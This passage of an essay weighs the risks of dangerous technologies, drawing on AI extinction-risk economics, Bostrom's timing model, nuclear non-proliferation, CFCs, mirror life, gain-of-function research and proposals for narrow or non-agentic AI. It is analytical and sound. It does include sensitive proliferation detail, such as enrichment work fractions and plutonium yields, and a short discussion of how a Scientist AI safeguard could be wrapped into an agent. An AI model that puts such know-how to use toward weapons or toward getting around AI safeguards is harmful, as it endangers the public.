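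AI Impacts reports the limit given by Aaronson, a computer scientist. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed the asteroid test, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. The upper bound on RHIC's risk based on supernovae, about 2 × 10^-9 a year, would narrowly fail this test. Kent rejected the reasoning anyway. He noted that everyone will die of something, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more die naturally.

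Kent's own limits are also open to objection. Radiation policy is unusually strict, and governments accept far more deaths from activities with large benefits, such as driving. It may also be impossible to show that a risk is below 10^-15. If the safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, meeting that limit would require the chance of disaster to be below one in a trillion even if the argument is wrong. Kent replied that it was too early to call such limits unworkable when nobody had seriously tried to meet them, and that more research could have tightened the bounds on RHIC's risk before the machine started.

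Kent's procedural advice is easier to accept. He wanted society to agree on risk limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and he wanted people with no stake in the experiment to debate whether it met them. Otherwise those in charge can declare whatever risk estimate they get acceptable. According to Kent, the American government authorized RHIC on the basis of the first, overconfident version of the review, and he knew of no attempt to get a new authorization after the review was revised. It may be hard to find independent people to check the physics, but setting the limit is mostly a judgment about values, which physicists are no better placed to make than anyone else.

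### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

Colliders offer knowledge, which is hard to weigh against lives. AI might also make everyone much richer, and economists have methods for comparing income with a risk of death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies these methods to extinction. In its simplest model, society uses a powerful AI for T years. In each year of use, consumption grows at a rate g, and there is a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption permanently.

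Let c be consumption per person and u(c) the well-being it provides, with death counted as zero. Expected well-being is then proportional to:

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT)

One more year of AI puts all of u(c) at risk with probability δ, so it costs δ × u(c). The extra consumption, g × c, adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption. Society should stop when the cost equals the gain, which happens when:

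u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' choices about dangerous work and safety suggest they value a year of life at about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so the left side is now about 6. Jones supposed that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing extinction. These figures give g/δ = 10, so society should keep using AI until people are rich enough for the left side to rise from 6 to 10.

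How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio then reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times its starting level, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

Most economists think the value of money falls faster than this. A common alternative, with current consumption set to 1, is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. People now have 6 units of well-being, and even infinite wealth could not give them more than 7. The ratio reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. If AI instead has a 2% yearly chance of causing extinction, g/δ is 5. That is below the ratio's current value of 6, so society should not use the AI at all under either assumption about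 well-being.

Jones described his risk figures as "completely made up", and his results should not be read as recommendations. They show that two people who agree exactly about the danger of AI can reach opposite conclusions because they value money differently. They also suggest that poor people, for whom more income matters most, should be willing to take larger risks than rich people.

### Longer lives and higher incomes

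Jones then considered a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds permanently. He calculated the largest risk worth taking, first if AI only raises incomes and then if it also halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years:

| Value of extra money | Result of success | Higher incomes only | Higher incomes and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (almost logarithmic) | 10% growth | 35% | 57% |
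| Falls slowly (almost logarithmic) | Infinite consumption | 93% | 95% |
| Falls quickly (ceiling on well-being) | 10% growth | 4.9% | 29% |
| Falls quickly (ceiling on well-being) | Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 30% |

If well-being is capped at 7 units, even infinite consumption can raise it by only one unit from its current 6, so it could not justify a risk above one in seven. Ordinary growth would provide part of that gain without AI, which halves the limit to 7.1%.

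Longer lives can justify much more risk than greater wealth can because, like avoiding extinction, they give people more years of life. A tenth car adds little to a rich person's well-being, but another year of good life is worth about as much as the one before. Someone who cares only about expected years of life should accept up to a 50% risk of death to double their remaining years.

This reasoning treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certainty that 10% of people die. Jones acknowledged that many people think extinction is worse, in which case the acceptable risk should be lower. Giving future people more weight also pushes the acceptable risk toward zero if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also lengthens lives, future people would benefit too, and in one of Jones's examples the acceptable risk rises above 90%. That example assumes a constant birth rate, so lower mortality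 makes the population grow faster forever, and the high figure reflects the model's assumptions more than it reflects AI itself.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

In Jones's model, people who do not use AI face no risk of extinction. That seems unrealistic in a world that already has nuclear weapons. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) examined what happens when halting technological progress is also dangerous.

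Goff (2025) explains that the analysis separates two kinds of risk. A state risk continues for as long as society stays at a given level of technology. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and ends once the technology is established. If a stage of development carries a 0.1% yearly risk and lasts 100 years, its total risk is about 10%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total falls to about 5%. Faster progress helps only if a safer stage eventually follows, since otherwise people would reach the next danger sooner.

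Trammell and Aschenbrenner also gave a reason to expect a safer period eventually. As people grow richer, additional consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, like the Kuznets curve economists have proposed for pollution. Faster growth would make the safer period arrive sooner.

Faster growth affects transition risks differently. According to a paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the total risk stays the same if faster growth only makes dangerous experiments happen sooner. But faster growth increases the total risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, perhaps because people have less time to check each result.

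A simple example shows how the two effects combine. Let s be the total state risk at the present speed and k the total transition risk. Suppose that moving x times as fast divides the first by x and multiplies the second by x. For small risks, the total is about:

s/x + kx

Total risk is lowest when society moves at x times its current speed, where x is the square root of state risk (s) divided by transition risk (k). If the state risk is 4% and the transition risk 1%, the safest speed is twice the current one, which reduces total risk from 5% to 4%. If the figures are reversed, the safest speed is half the current one. Complete stagnation is never safest while any state risk remains. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high".

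Their result may fail if policy is bad enough that richer societies do not buy more safety. The 2024 version also dealt with all technologies accelerating together, whereas a race to build superintelligence speeds up one dangerous technology ahead of its safeguards. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised this problem, citing Yudkowsky's view that faster growth helps people build unsafe AI more than it helps them build safe AI. The model is therefore a good argument against halting growth in general, but it gives only weak support for accelerating AI.

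### Deaths from too much caution

Avoiding a dangerous technology can also cause deaths. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by supplying electricity that would otherwise have come from fossil fuels. That is more than 400 times the number of early cancer deaths projected from Chernobyl.

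Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected that fossil fuels were not the only alternative, since the money spent on reactors could have paid for renewable energy and more efficient use of electricity. If clean alternatives had replaced half of the reactors' output, the estimate would fall to about 920,000. This criticism is stronger for reactors planned today than for those of the 1970s, when wind and solar power were far more expensive.

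The estimate also leaves out any effect of civilian reactors on the spread of nuclear weapons. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 4,300 chance of extinction amounts to about 1.84 million expected deaths. If nuclear power had raised the risk of extinction by that much, those expected deaths would have cancelled the benefit. Nobody knows whether it did, but a small catastrophic risk can outweigh a large and well-documented gain.

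### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a similar argument about delaying AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

His simplest model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching it increases average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance of failure, so any x below about 97% is low enough.

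The choice changes if waiting makes AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate afterward, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula implies that people should launch at once if the risk is below:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This limit is about 19%, given his death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400 and safety research that reduces the risk by 10% a year. At higher risks, waiting is better, usually for a few years rather than decades.

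Bostrom's model overstates the harm of short delays because its death rate is too high. It assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year, which would be 200 million deaths, but the actual figure is 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying every year, whereas real death rates are low for most of life and rise steeply in old age. With the actual number of deaths, the highest risk that would justify launching at once falls from 19% to about 6%.

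He also considers that people may value the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth, but with the figure he uses for this, the 97% limit falls only to about 93%. He adds that safety research might become much faster once researchers have a finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military programs, or become permanent.

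The most important assumption is that only people alive today count. Under that assumption, a one-year delay leads to up to 62 million deaths, so it must reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the 10^16 possible future people in Bostrom's earlier work count equally, a reduction of 1 in 160 million is enough. He left that wider analysis for later and wrote that his results did not by themselves support any policy.

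Some readers found this disclaimer inadequate. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accused Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown a reckless conclusion, and worried that policymakers would take the paper literally. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the paper as general support for acceleration. The reply was that a moral view can have several parts, which are worth examining one at a time. This is a fair defense of the method, but the part Bostrom postponed could reverse the result.

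Häggström also doubted that most people want what the model assumes. He thought few, if asked, would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom could reply that people have not thought carefully about such an unfamiliar offer, but that would not entitle anyone to accept it for them.

### Who may accept a risk for everyone

A patient can consent to the risks of surgery, but nobody has asked the world's population to accept the risks of superintelligence. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives the example of a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. The passenger can refuse the offer, but someone who objects to a dangerous experiment on the other side of the world usually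 cannot refuse the risk it creates.

So far, small groups have made these decisions. During the Second World War, a few scientists and officials secretly judged the risk of igniting the atmosphere. People can send radio messages to possible alien civilizations without permission, although critics fear a hostile reply. In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that a body broadly representing humanity should decide whether to send such messages, but AI Impacts reports that the academy never adopted it.

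Leaving the choice to developers is especially risky because they may gain more than everyone else. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that selfish people should accept an even higher risk. Someone who expects to die within 20 years has a strong personal reason to hurry, even if waiting would be better for future generations.

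Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This would be a large improvement on a decision by a few companies, but a majority could still risk the lives of those who voted no, and young children and future people cannot vote. By Bostrom's reasoning, the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable, so the result might depend on whose interests a government chose to protect.

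Delay also affects people who have not consented to it, such as patients who die waiting for a cure. But exposing healthy people to a new danger is different from failing to rescue people from an existing disease, and most medical ethics treats the former as needing consent. A mistaken launch might also be permanent, whereas a delay can be ended later. These are reasons to require stronger agreement for going ahead than for waiting, at least while waiting still makes the technology safer.

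### Whether expected value is the right rule

Most of these arguments use expected value, which makes practical sense for ordinary risks. An insurance company that accepts thousands of small, favorable bets will almost certainly come out ahead, because its gains pay for its losses. This reasoning doesn't extend to existential risks, because a civilization that loses everything cannot make up the loss on later bets.

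Suppose a technology has a 51% chance of doubling the value of the future and a 49% chance of ending it. The expected value of the future with the technology is 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 times its value without it, so someone who maximizes expected value would accept the gamble. They would also accept it ten times in a row, which raises the expected value to about 1.22 times the original. But the chance that anyone survives all ten gambles is 0.51^10, or about 0.1%. The high average comes entirely from that small chance of a future worth 1,024 times as much.

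One alternative is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This rule would forbid any experiment that might end the world, however small the probability. But it gives no guidance when every option includes some chance of extinction. Even a society that gave up advanced technology could die out after an asteroid impact, so the rule doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction from a 50% risk.

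Another approach still compares benefits by expected value but also limits the total risk of extinction. For instance, governments might decide that new technologies should add no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction over a century. If they expected 100 dangerous projects in that time, each could add about a 1 in 100,000 chance. This prevents a long series of individually attractive gambles from adding up to near-certain extinction. But the total is arbitrary, and a strict limit could block a technology that would reduce other risks by more than it added. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's distinction suggests correcting for this by subtracting any existing danger that a new technology removes. The developer would then need good evidence that the technology really removes it, because claiming a benefit is much easier than demonstrating it.

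## Whether the dangerous part can be separated from the useful part

If people can get a technology's benefit without its danger, they don't have to weigh the benefit against a catastrophe. People have managed this with some technologies, although von Neumann thought useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Separation is easier when a substitute gives the same benefit without the danger. It is also easier when the danger depends on a scarce input, such as a rare metal, which a government can track more easily than an idea. And it is easier when the dangerous step is distinct from the useful ones, because a law can then forbid only that step.

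Past bans give these conditions some support. Sandberg, in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*, found that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can impose and enforce the ban. Most countries have banned human reproductive cloning, and the bans seem to hold mainly because few people want it. American export controls on strong encryption largely failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. None of the bans he examined worked perfectly, so whether a ban is enough depends largely on how much harm a single violation can do.

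### Safe and dangerous atoms

In 1946 a group of consultants to the American government tried to separate the dangerous uses of nuclear energy from the rest. David Lilienthal led the group, and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, was a member. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough fissile material of the right quality, or building the weapon. An international agency would own and run all the dangerous activities, while countries and companies could do the others.

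The plan relied on uranium being scarce and necessary for any kind of large-scale atomic energy. The consultants noted that the problem would be vastly harder if clay or iron could do the same job. They concluded that inspection alone could not give reasonable security if each country ran its own plutonium-producing reactors and promised not to make bombs, and that the ban itself would encourage cheating.

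| Activity | Class in 1946 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | Safe | No use in making a bomb |
| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Safe | Too little material, of the wrong quality |
| Power reactors with denatured fuel | Safe with some supervision | Turning the fuel into bombs would take two or three years |
| Mining and refining uranium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material |
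| Enriching uranium, or making and extracting plutonium | Dangerous | Supplies the fissile material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Supplies the weapon |

"Denatured" nuclear fuel contains an added isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight, that makes the fuel unsuitable for bombs but still usable in reactors. Ordinary chemistry cannot remove the isotope, so a country that seized the fuel would have to build a separation plant before it could make a bomb, which would give other countries time to react.

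The consultants knew that the safe and dangerous parts of their plan depended on each other. The fuel for safe reactors had to come from dangerous plants, and they expected dangerous reactors to produce about as much power as safe ones. They also warned that the line between safe and dangerous would move as technology changed.

Some of the public thought denaturing was a complete solution. In April the US Department of State (1946) released a statement by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Bethe, Compton and Oppenheimer, who wrote that denaturing could not by itself remove the danger of atomic war. With some materials, they wrote, it would only weaken the bomb. They added that it would be unwise to count on even a year's warning unless everyone could be reasonably sure that no separation plant already existed.

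Denaturing has worked well for uranium, because uranium that is mostly uranium-238 cannot make a practical bomb. It has worked much less well for plutonium, which is denatured by plutonium-240, an isotope that builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. Plutonium-240 releases neutrons spontaneously, and these can start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has split. But an early start only makes the explosion smaller. A 1997 American government assessment estimated that a bomb of simple design would still yield one or a few kilotons if the chain reaction started at the worst possible moment, which is enough to wreck the center of a city.

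In 1962 the United States tested a nuclear device made with reactor-grade plutonium under the Nevada desert, a fact it declassified in 1977. Gregory Jones (2013), in a paper on the device's plutonium-240 content, reports that the yield was below 20 kilotons and that the details have been disputed ever since. The US Department of Energy will not say how much plutonium the device contained. In 1962, "reactor-grade" covered any plutonium with more than 7% plutonium-240, while the plutonium in today's spent fuel usually contains far more.

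The physicist Alexander DeVolpi argues that heavily irradiated plutonium is, for practical purposes, already demilitarized. He is probably right that an established nuclear power would not want it, but a government or group with no better material might accept an unreliable bomb. The 1946 plan had to work against such governments and groups.

### The bargain over peaceful use

The Soviet Union rejected the American plan based on the report, and the international monopoly never came into being. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a looser arrangement, Atoms for Peace. The United States and other suppliers would share reactors, fuel and training with countries that promised to use them peacefully, and a new International Atomic Energy Agency would check that they kept the promise. Each country would run its own plants under inspection, which the consultants of 1946 had thought inadequate.

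The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this arrangement into a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to accept inspection. In return, the treaty recognized their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and countries that already had nuclear weapons agreed to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

Peaceful use can bring a country most of the way to a bomb. About 140 kilograms of natural uranium contain one kilogram of uranium-235, the isotope that fissions easily. A plant has to reduce those 140 kilograms to about 22 to make reactor fuel with 4.5% uranium-235, and then to just over one to make weapons material at 90%. The plant therefore removes most of the unwanted uranium while making reactor fuel, which takes about three-quarters of the separation work needed for weapons material.

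Power reactors also make plutonium as they run. *Findings on Plutonium*, published by CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, puts the output of a large reactor at 200 to 300 kilograms a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms, so one such reactor makes enough for 25 to 37 bombs a year. But the plutonium is in intensely radioactive spent fuel, and nobody can use it without a reprocessing plant to extract it.

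India showed in May 1974 that a reactor supplied for peaceful use could also produce material for a nuclear explosive. Canada had supplied the research reactor at Trombay, near Mumbai, and the United States its heavy water, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and exploded a device in the Rajasthan desert. It had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The 1946 consultants had wanted safeguards that did not depend on the motives of whoever ran the plant, but Trombay had few of these.

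Supplier countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts exports of enrichment and reprocessing equipment. Separation works best in practice when a country buys low-enriched fuel abroad, runs it through its power stations and never builds an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The United Arab Emirates agreed to this in 2009 and now gets a large share of its electricity from reactors. For such a country, the dangerous steps are separate from the useful one, although someone else still has to enrich the fuel. Many governments refuse to make the same promise because they do not want to depend on foreign suppliers or give up a right that others keep.

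### Replacing the gases that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were excellent refrigerants because they boil at convenient temperatures, do not burn and are not very toxic. They damage the ozone layer because they contain chlorine and last for decades, long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight breaks them apart there, and each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. A good refrigerant does not need chlorine or a long life in the air, so chemists could look for molecules that had the useful properties without the harmful ones.

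Few of these substitutes were on sale when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. DuPont, the largest producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop them in about five years if regulation created a market. The treaty at first required only a 50% cut in CFCs. In 1990, when alternatives looked more certain, governments agreed to a full phase-out. They allowed exemptions for uses that had no substitute yet, notably asthma inhalers. A credible prospect of substitutes was enough for governments to start restricting CFCs, and the treaty then helped get those substitutes developed.

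The cost was modest for a change of this size. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated it at $235 billion worldwide up to 2060. The study put the avoided damage to fisheries, crops and materials at $459 billion, not counting the skin cancers prevented. According to the 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, countries have phased out nearly 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. If policies stay in place, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NASA and the US weather agency NOAA ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992, though weather affects its size from year to year.

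Many of the replacement refrigerants, called HFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down as well. They could act gradually because damage to the ozone layer or the climate depends on the total amount released. A factory that cheats for a few years delays the recovery but does not prevent it. When people cite the Montreal Protocol as a model for other dangers, this tolerance for some violations matters as much as the availability of substitutes.

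### Mirror life

GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that a participant at the Geneva meeting asked how the rest of the world could hold to account the few countries able to create mirror life. Two panelists pointed to the treaty on CFCs, which countries had complied with because its benefits were broad.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each of these molecules. Nobody has made one, but the idea once attracted much enthusiasm, partly because it seemed safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls that George Church, a Harvard geneticist, and the writer Ed Regis presented mirror life as naturally contained because it would not interact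 with other organisms. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million in 2019 for work toward synthetic mirror cells.

In December 2024 Church and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal. Katarzyna Adamala, the first author, had worked toward mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The scientists argued that mirror bacteria would be dangerous because they fail to interact with ordinary life. Immune systems recognize invaders partly by cutting up their proteins, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Mirror bacteria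 could still feed on nutrients that have no handedness, and *E. coli* grows well on these in the laboratory. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

They doubted that containment would prevent this. Biologists could make the bacteria depend on a chemical not found in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and someone could deliberately remove it from an existing strain. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people, but nobody could spread them through every ecosystem.

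Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and a mirror cell might be used to manufacture them. Adamala and colleagues argue for giving up the mirror organism because chemists can make the molecules by other means. They would permit research on mirror proteins, mirror RNA and most synthetic cells, but forbid work aimed at a mirror bacterium. They would also forbid two late steps toward one: making a complete mirror genome, and making a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell.

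Mirror proteins are still difficult to produce at large scale without mirror cells, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) note in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*. They nevertheless conclude that mirror molecules are worth pursuing and that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits. They also point out that the safest laboratories are too small and restrictive for commercial production, so mirror cells would have to be grown under weaker containment to provide the benefit that might justify creating them.

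The main dissenter is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China. Zhu (2025) agrees that nobody should create an organism that endangers health or the environment, but he thinks limits on basic research are premature. His group needed almost four years to synthesize a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been working on a simplified mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, since 2016 and is still years from finishing. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands more components, and researchers cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from ready-made biological parts. Zhu proposes treating the first such ordinary cell as a checkpoint, after which governments would still have time to write rules.

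The checkpoint would work if building a mirror bacterium took much longer than building an ordinary one. Zhu has good reason to expect this, since chemists would have to make every mirror part from scratch. But Adamala and colleagues stress that once someone can build an ordinary bacterium from fully synthetic parts, the same method should work with mirror parts, and that engineers might also convert an ordinary cell step by step. A rule adopted before the checkpoint would hinder little research if few people want to take the step it forbids. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the signatories do not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

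The mirror ribosome is the hardest case to separate. Zhu thinks one would greatly speed up drug discovery, because it could quickly make many different mirror proteins. At a September 2025 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that it might be a red line, since a ribosome that could help copy itself might lead to a living cell. Other participants thought large technical hurdles would remain. If Ellington is right, the dangerous step comes before the mirror genome, and banning it would mean giving up some of the medical benefit.

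The size of the danger is also in doubt. Zhu points out that the sugars on a cell's surface have less uniform handedness than proteins do, so a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins alone. Imperiale and Casadevall add that the anthrax bacterium coats itself in a mirror amino acid and that vaccinated mice can make antibodies against the coating. If mirror microbes already live somewhere on Earth, the risk from new ones is probably smaller, but nobody has found any.

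Despite these doubts, scientific bodies have reached similar conclusions about the organism. In 2025, participants in the anniversary meeting at Asilomar signed an entreaty, quoted by Think Global Health, asking that nobody create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. By March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board had published *Mirror Life*, which called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", and asked for international red lines. The National Academies workshop produced no consensus recommendations. The workshop was requested by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which is advised by signatories of the 2024 warning, but Zhu's side was also well represented in the discussion.

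Governments have mostly consulted rather than legislated; the British government, for example, held a roundtable in January 2025. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* urges the United States to start by reaching an understanding with China, and argues that secrecy would fail because the materials and skills are available around the world. Scarcity therefore offers limited protection, although Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases of mirror-image DNA building blocks.

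Mirror life meets the conditions for separation better than nuclear energy does, because the useful molecules can be made without the organism. But enforcement would have to be much stricter than for CFCs, because one laboratory that broke the rule could cause irreversible harm, while the ozone layer can withstand a good deal of CFC smuggling.

### Research that enhances pathogens

Biologists who alter viruses to make them more dangerous disagree with critics who say other research could replace these experiments. In 2011, Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered bird flu to learn whether it could naturally evolve the ability to spread through the air, and which mutations to watch for.

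Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued in 2014 that safer methods could provide most of the benefit. Researchers can study single viral proteins in a test tube, compare strains that have already infected people, or work on vaccines that protect against many kinds of flu. Defenders of the experiments answered that transmission depends on several properties working together, so only a complete virus in a living animal can show whether it spreads. Both claims seem right, since the alternatives serve vaccine development well but cannot fully answer Fouchier's question. The dispute is about how useful that answer is. Critics doubt that it helps much, because the same mutation can act differently in another strain and health agencies sequence too few animal viruses to notice the mutation in time.

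The other two conditions are of little help. Many countries have laboratories that could do the work, and it requires no material as rare as enriched uranium. The dangerous step is not distinct either, because a list of mutations to watch for in birds also shows which mutations to make. These problems, along with wildly different estimates of how often an altered flu virus might escape, help explain why the two sides have not settled on a rule.

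American policy has changed repeatedly. The government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in October 2014, then replaced the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017. A broader oversight policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful in any of several listed ways. The order also ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. Violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Officials had 120 days to write a replacement policy and missed the deadline. The order could not by itself stop privately funded research, so it called for a separate plan for that research.

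The boundary between dangerous and useful research proved hard to draw. *Nature* reported in July 2025 that the National Institutes of Health had suspended dozens of pathogen studies, some on tuberculosis. Many ordinary experiments give a microbe a new ability, such as resistance to a drug, but very few of these experiments could start a pandemic. Imperiale and Casadevall blame loose use of the term "gain of function" for much of the dispute. They think the discussion of mirror life has an advantage because it began before anyone did the dangerous experiment.

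### Narrow and non-agentic AI

Some AI developers hope to offer a substitute for general superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), writing as head of Microsoft AI, proposes systems that far exceed people in particular fields and have strict limits on their autonomy. His main example is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of difficult published cases and doctors solved about 20%. He thinks a series of specialized systems would be easier to contain than one system that could do everything.

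Separating the dangerous part from the useful part is plausible for many purposes, since a patient who wants a correct diagnosis does not need a machine that can also run a company. But the diagnostic system worked by coordinating general-purpose language models, including one from OpenAI. If the best specialist tools are built on general models, somebody still has to make the general models. The comparison with doctors was also rather unfair, because the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. Suleyman concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, and that he has not met anyone with a reassuring answer on how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter.

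Bengio would remove the system's goals instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes how his proposed non-acting AI, called "Scientist AI", would work. One component would generate theories to explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability that reflects its uncertainty. Researchers could use Scientist AI to plan experiments. It could also serve as a safeguard on other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

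This would help with the danger that worries Bengio most, since the system would have no goals of its own to protect. But the separation may be easy to undo. A user could ask which action is most likely to achieve some aim, carry it out, report the result and ask again. A simple program could do the same automatically, and the system and program together would behave much like an agent. Companies would have a strong incentive to write that program, since customers will usually pay more for a finished task than for advice about it. Even without acting, the system could still tell someone how to make a virus.

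### Different versions for different users

A developer that cannot remove a dangerous ability can try to limit who can use it. For example, an AI company might give a small group of vetted testers access to a model's full hacking abilities and give the public a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

None of the three conditions holds very well here. Finding a weakness in a bank's software takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or to rob the bank. The restriction separates users, much as a pharmacy separates people with a prescription from people without one. It can still do good if trusted defenders use the time it gives them to fix the weaknesses they find. But it disadvantages those left out, such as a small hospital that has to defend itself without the best tools, and it depends on the developer choosing the right people and keeping the model from being stolen.

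### Whether understanding itself is dual use

Nielsen doubts that any such arrangement can work for a sufficiently powerful truth-seeking AI, because he considers deep understanding of reality intrinsically dual use. His example is quantum mechanics, which helped produce semiconductors, modern materials and much of molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Physicists in the 1920s could not have made the beneficial uses possible without also making the weapons possible, because the same equations describe both.

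He also expects unrestricted AI systems to be easier to build than safe ones. "Understand the world as well as possible" is a clear goal that developers can test against reality. A safe system also needs a boundary between acceptable and dangerous truths, and people disagree about where it belongs. Armies are unlikely to accept a system that conceals what it knows about weapons, and some open-source developers will object to any concealment.

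Nielsen is persuasive about basic theory, but the history of quantum mechanics also shows that a weapon can require much more than theory. Students everywhere learn the physics of fission, but very few could get enriched uranium. Nielsen reports that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought a very simple bomb was possible, and that Taylor's remarks led at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built such a bomb, perhaps because the fissile material is still so hard to get. Similarly, the biologists who gave up work on mirror bacteria could keep studying mirror molecules.

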